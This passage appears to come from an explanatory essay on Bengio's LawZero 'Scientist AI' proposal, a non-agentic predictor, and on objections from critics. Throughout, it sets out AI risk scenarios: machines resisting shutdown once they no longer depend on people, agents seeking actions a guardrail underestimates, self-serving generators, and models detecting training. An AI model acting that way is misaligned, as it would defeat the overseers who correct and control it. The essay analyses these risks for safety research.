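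### Two theories about a lake

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory counts for more if it is short and fits the data well. If it takes *b* bits to write down, and *L* is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true, then its weight is proportional to:

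2^(−*b*) × *L*

Suppose the fish in a lake are dying. One theory blames warm water and takes 20 bits. Another adds a leak from a factory and takes 23 bits, so it starts with an eighth of the first theory's weight. If the observed deaths are 16 times as likely under the factory theory, it ends up with twice the weight of the heat theory, or probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Someone then asks whether the fish will recover if the factory closes. If the factory theory gives this a 90% chance and the heat theory gives it 30%, the answer is:

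(2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.7

A neural network trained in the usual way may settle on one of several good explanations and become overconfident. Averaging over the explanations is meant to avoid this.

### Ranking experiments

To learn more about the lake, the system needs new data. The 2025 proposal is to rank possible experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the theories. If the theories have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the uncertainty in bits is:

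*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂)

With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, *H* is 0.92. The expected information from an experiment is the current *H* minus the average *H* after the result.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result (factory theory, heat theory) | Average uncertainty afterwards | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check again for dead fish | 100%, 100% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Use a cheap chemical test | 80%, 20% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
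| Use a perfect laboratory test | 100%, 0% | 0 | 0.92 |

There are too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator that more often suggests experiments expected to yield more information. The training could use imaginary cases, in which the system would pick an experiment, assume that one theory is true, generate a result, and calculate how much that result would reveal. A second copy of the Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical suggestions. People would then run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

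Training would improve the system's predictions, but people would have to collect new data. If they never tested the lake, the Scientist AI would keep giving the fish a 70% chance of recovery. In *The Scientist AI*, a later overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept this, writing that the system has "no drive to resolve uncertainty" by intervening in the world. A curious robot would go and get a water sample. The experiment generator ranks options much as a curiosity reward would, so the 2025 design includes a preference for information in a narrow sense, but the system has no way to act on it.

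### What LawZero has done since

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit institute in Montreal, in June 2025. Its initial funding was $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, or $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems.

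LawZero has since worked out how to keep goals from entering the system during training. A model can pick up goals by imitating human writing, which Drexler calls the mimicry channel. LawZero's remedy is *contextualization*, labelling most text with who said it and when. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that although the Sun doesn't revolve around the Earth, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. A model trained on labelled text would learn to explain a character's plea for her life rather than imitate it.

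Another source is feedback from the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. To remove this incentive, LawZero requires *consequence-invariance*, meaning that training only compares the system's predictions with a fixed set of data and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. People can later add the observed effects of an answer to the data for a new training run. A summary of an interview by the podcaster Rob Wiblin compares the result to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

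In 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider harms that would require many coordinated false answers. They prove, under certain assumptions, that:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but does not measure either, and *C* could be large if some feature that training favours were correlated with dangerous answers. The bound also does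 not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor.

LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This raises the possibility that a model could detect that it is in training, but the experiments don't test the Scientist AI design. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. As of November, LawZero doesn't seem to have reported results from a complete Scientist AI. The safety paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

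### Learners that choose their own data

Branwen doubts that machines need to value curiosity for its own sake, but in an essay on "tool" and "agent" AIs, he argues that systems that only answer questions will lose out to systems that act. He gives two reasons. The first is commercial: a person who has to read and approve every suggestion slows the work down, so a company that removes the person will tend to beat one that doesn't.

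The second reason is that learning involves many choices, including which examples to study, which part of a picture to examine and how long to think before answering. Branwen argues that a system that learns to make these choices well will become more intelligent than one that takes whatever data it gets.

Suppose a courier charges extra above a certain weight, and a learner has to find the limit among 1,024 possibilities. A passive learner sees the prices of parcels of random weights, and after ten parcels about 170 possible limits remain on average. An active learner can ask for the price of a parcel in the middle of the remaining range, which halves the possibilities each time, and so finds the limit after ten.

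Bengio and colleagues answer a similar objection in the safety paper by separating the part that acts from the predictor, which has to stay neutral. People or an ordinary program could search databases, run simulations and do experiments, then give the predictor the results. If a component learns to choose these searches, it should be judged by how much the predictions improve, not by its effect on the world. In the courier example, the predictor could identify the most informative parcel and someone else could ask for its price.

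This answers much of the argument about learning, but not the commercial argument. Waiting a day for human approval hardly matters when a laboratory test takes a month, but it makes research thousands of times slower when a software experiment takes a second. A company could automate the approvals, but that would make the whole system closer to an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what would achieve some goal and carrying out the answers.

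Branwen's argument about learning requires only one drive, a preference for information. The learner has to prefer the parcel in the middle to a random one. It doesn't have to care about its own future, since the choice would be just as good if its owner planned to delete it after the tenth parcel. The commercial argument doesn't require a survival drive either, because a company can buy a fast system without one.

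### Thinking that a goal steers

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work somewhat like the human brain, objects that prediction alone won't produce new ideas. A mathematician with a hard problem tries a small case, notices a pattern, drops an approach that isn't working and goes back to an older one. At each step she chooses what to think about next in order to solve the problem. Byrnes argues that people learn to choose thoughts partly the way they learn to choose movements, because the brain reinforces the ones that help.

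A system trained only on existing text can learn what usually follows a given thought, but that text doesn't include what follows an idea no one has had. The system would have to search for it, and there are far too many possible thoughts to search without some way of telling which ones bring it closer to an answer. If Byrnes is right, a Scientist AI will either have something like a goal or have few new ideas.

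LawZero responds by letting one part of the system be less neutral than the rest. In the design that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, a *generator* proposes hypotheses, builds arguments and selects which features of a problem to focus on. The design tolerates misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator because a neutral *estimator* judges them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but trustworthy checker can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

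Much of Byrnes's argument still holds under this reply, since the generator now does the steered thinking. The reply also works only if checking an idea is easier than inventing it. That is true of formal proofs, because a computer can check a proof it could never have found. It is less clear for a new theory of depression, where the evidence is incomplete and a clever but wrong argument could look convincing.

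The search also remains hard. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare it to a visually impaired person looking for mountains with only an altimeter. She can make good guesses based on the mountains she has already found, but she can't be sure she hasn't missed one unless she visits every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate. This would stop it from overlooking a known theory but wouldn't lead it to an unknown one.

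Byrnes's objection requires the generator to have a bounded goal, such as finding a short explanation for the deaths of the fish. The generator can stop when it finds one or runs out of time. If it planned far enough ahead, it might treat an early shutdown as an obstacle, for the reason Omohundro gave. But its goal would still be to explain the deaths, and the argument gives it no reason to preserve itself after that.

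### Persistence as a kind of wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that sufficiently hard problems require tenacity. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use curing diseases as an example. Curing Alzheimer's disease might take only some simple drug discoveries, while curing cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology. To cure ageing, they expect an AI would have to persist through obstacles, work out what it needed to know, and design and run its own experiments.

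Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any mind could achieve as much as humanity has without some tenacity. Their evidence comes partly from human history. Prehistoric people who kept pursuing a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than those who idled, and tenacious people and institutions later solved humanity's big scientific and engineering problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it despite obstacles, even if it doesn't feel determined. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, pursued victory without a passion for chess.

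They also expect AI companies to produce tenacious systems, whether or not anyone plans it, because companies train for success on difficult tasks. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which behaved in a driven way in a computer-security test although OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general.

A defender of the Scientist AI can reply that tenacity could belong to the research programme instead of the predictor. A hospital can study a disease for eighty years, even after every researcher who began the work has retired. Similarly, a team could ask a Scientist AI 10,000 questions about ageing over several years. The system would start afresh with each question, while the team would remember the answers and decide what to ask next. Bengio and colleagues also note that AI has already advanced science without being an agent, most famously by predicting how proteins fold.

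However, protein folding was a well-defined problem that people had chosen. A cure for ageing might involve thousands of connected decisions that only the machine understood well enough to make. People would then have to follow advice they couldn't judge, and the machine would in effect be running the project. The reply is convincing as long as people can understand the work well enough to direct it. We don't know which important problems are too complex for that.

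The argument again requires a task goal, although a much larger one. The goal is still bounded, since the project could end once the cure works. Like the coffee robot, an AI that wanted the cure would have a reason to stay switched on only while that helped its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of evolution makes a survival drive look less necessary. They note that evolution could have given people a single overriding drive to have descendants, but instead gave them separate desires, such as a desire for hot meals, that helped them reproduce without having reproduction as their object. A machine could likewise persist because it wants to cure a disease, and not because it wants to continue existing.

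### Needs built in or goals left out

Man and Damasio want to make machines vulnerable so that they will have something to care about, and *AGI Needs Hunger* goes further, treating an internal energy need as essential. Bengio instead proposes a learner designed to have no goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, he writes that AI research, including his own, has long taken human intelligence as its model, and he asks whether it is still wise to imitate people now that machines are approaching or surpassing human abilities.

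| | Building survival needs in | Leaving goals out |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new problems | The machine's needs and the threats it meets | People, with help from a ranking of experiments |
| Expected gain | Goals of its own, creativity and the ability to look after itself | Honest predictions, scientific help and a check on other AI systems |
| Main risk accepted | Conflict with people over shutdown and resources | Slower work, and dependence on people to ask good questions |
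| What remains unproven | That a stake in survival makes machines learn more | That a system without goals can make difficult discoveries |

Bengio and colleagues describe the first risk in their 2025 proposal. A machine with a strong wish to survive has to find a way to avoid being turned off. It has a reason to cooperate with people as long as it depends on them for electricity and repairs, but it loses that reason if it becomes powerful enough to do without them. They add that well-meaning people might give a machine a survival goal just because they want to interact with something more human.

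Man and Damasio also see a danger in machines that care only about themselves. They suggest that a machine with self-interest should also have empathy, so that the feelings of others affect its own. Suppose a care robot with a nearly empty battery is heading to its charger when a patient falls. Its need for power gives it a reason to keep going, but with empathy, the patient's distress would also feel bad to the robot, and it might stay to help.

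Whether the robot stayed would depend on which feeling was stronger. An engineer would have to trust the robot to learn that balance or set it directly, even though Man and Damasio had hoped that such a machine would find its own values. The robot could also relieve its empathic distress by leaving the room, as people sometimes do. If engineers could make empathy reliable, it isn't obvious why they should add self-interest. Man and Damasio's best answer is probably that a machine can't share another's pain unless it can be hurt itself. Even if that's true, a machine might still behave considerately without empathy.

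LawZero accepts different risks, including misuse. A Scientist AI with no goals would not refuse to help someone make a poison, so LawZero plans to have the system estimate the chance that each answer would lead to harm before releasing it. In one example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The check protects against careless use, but an owner could remove it.

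The two approaches could also be combined. Bengio and colleagues propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the chance of harm is too high. If the care robot planned to unplug a patient's ventilator to charge its battery, the guardrail could stop it. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent. A robot that needed power would have a reason to look for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimated, and the guardrail would have no motive to catch them.
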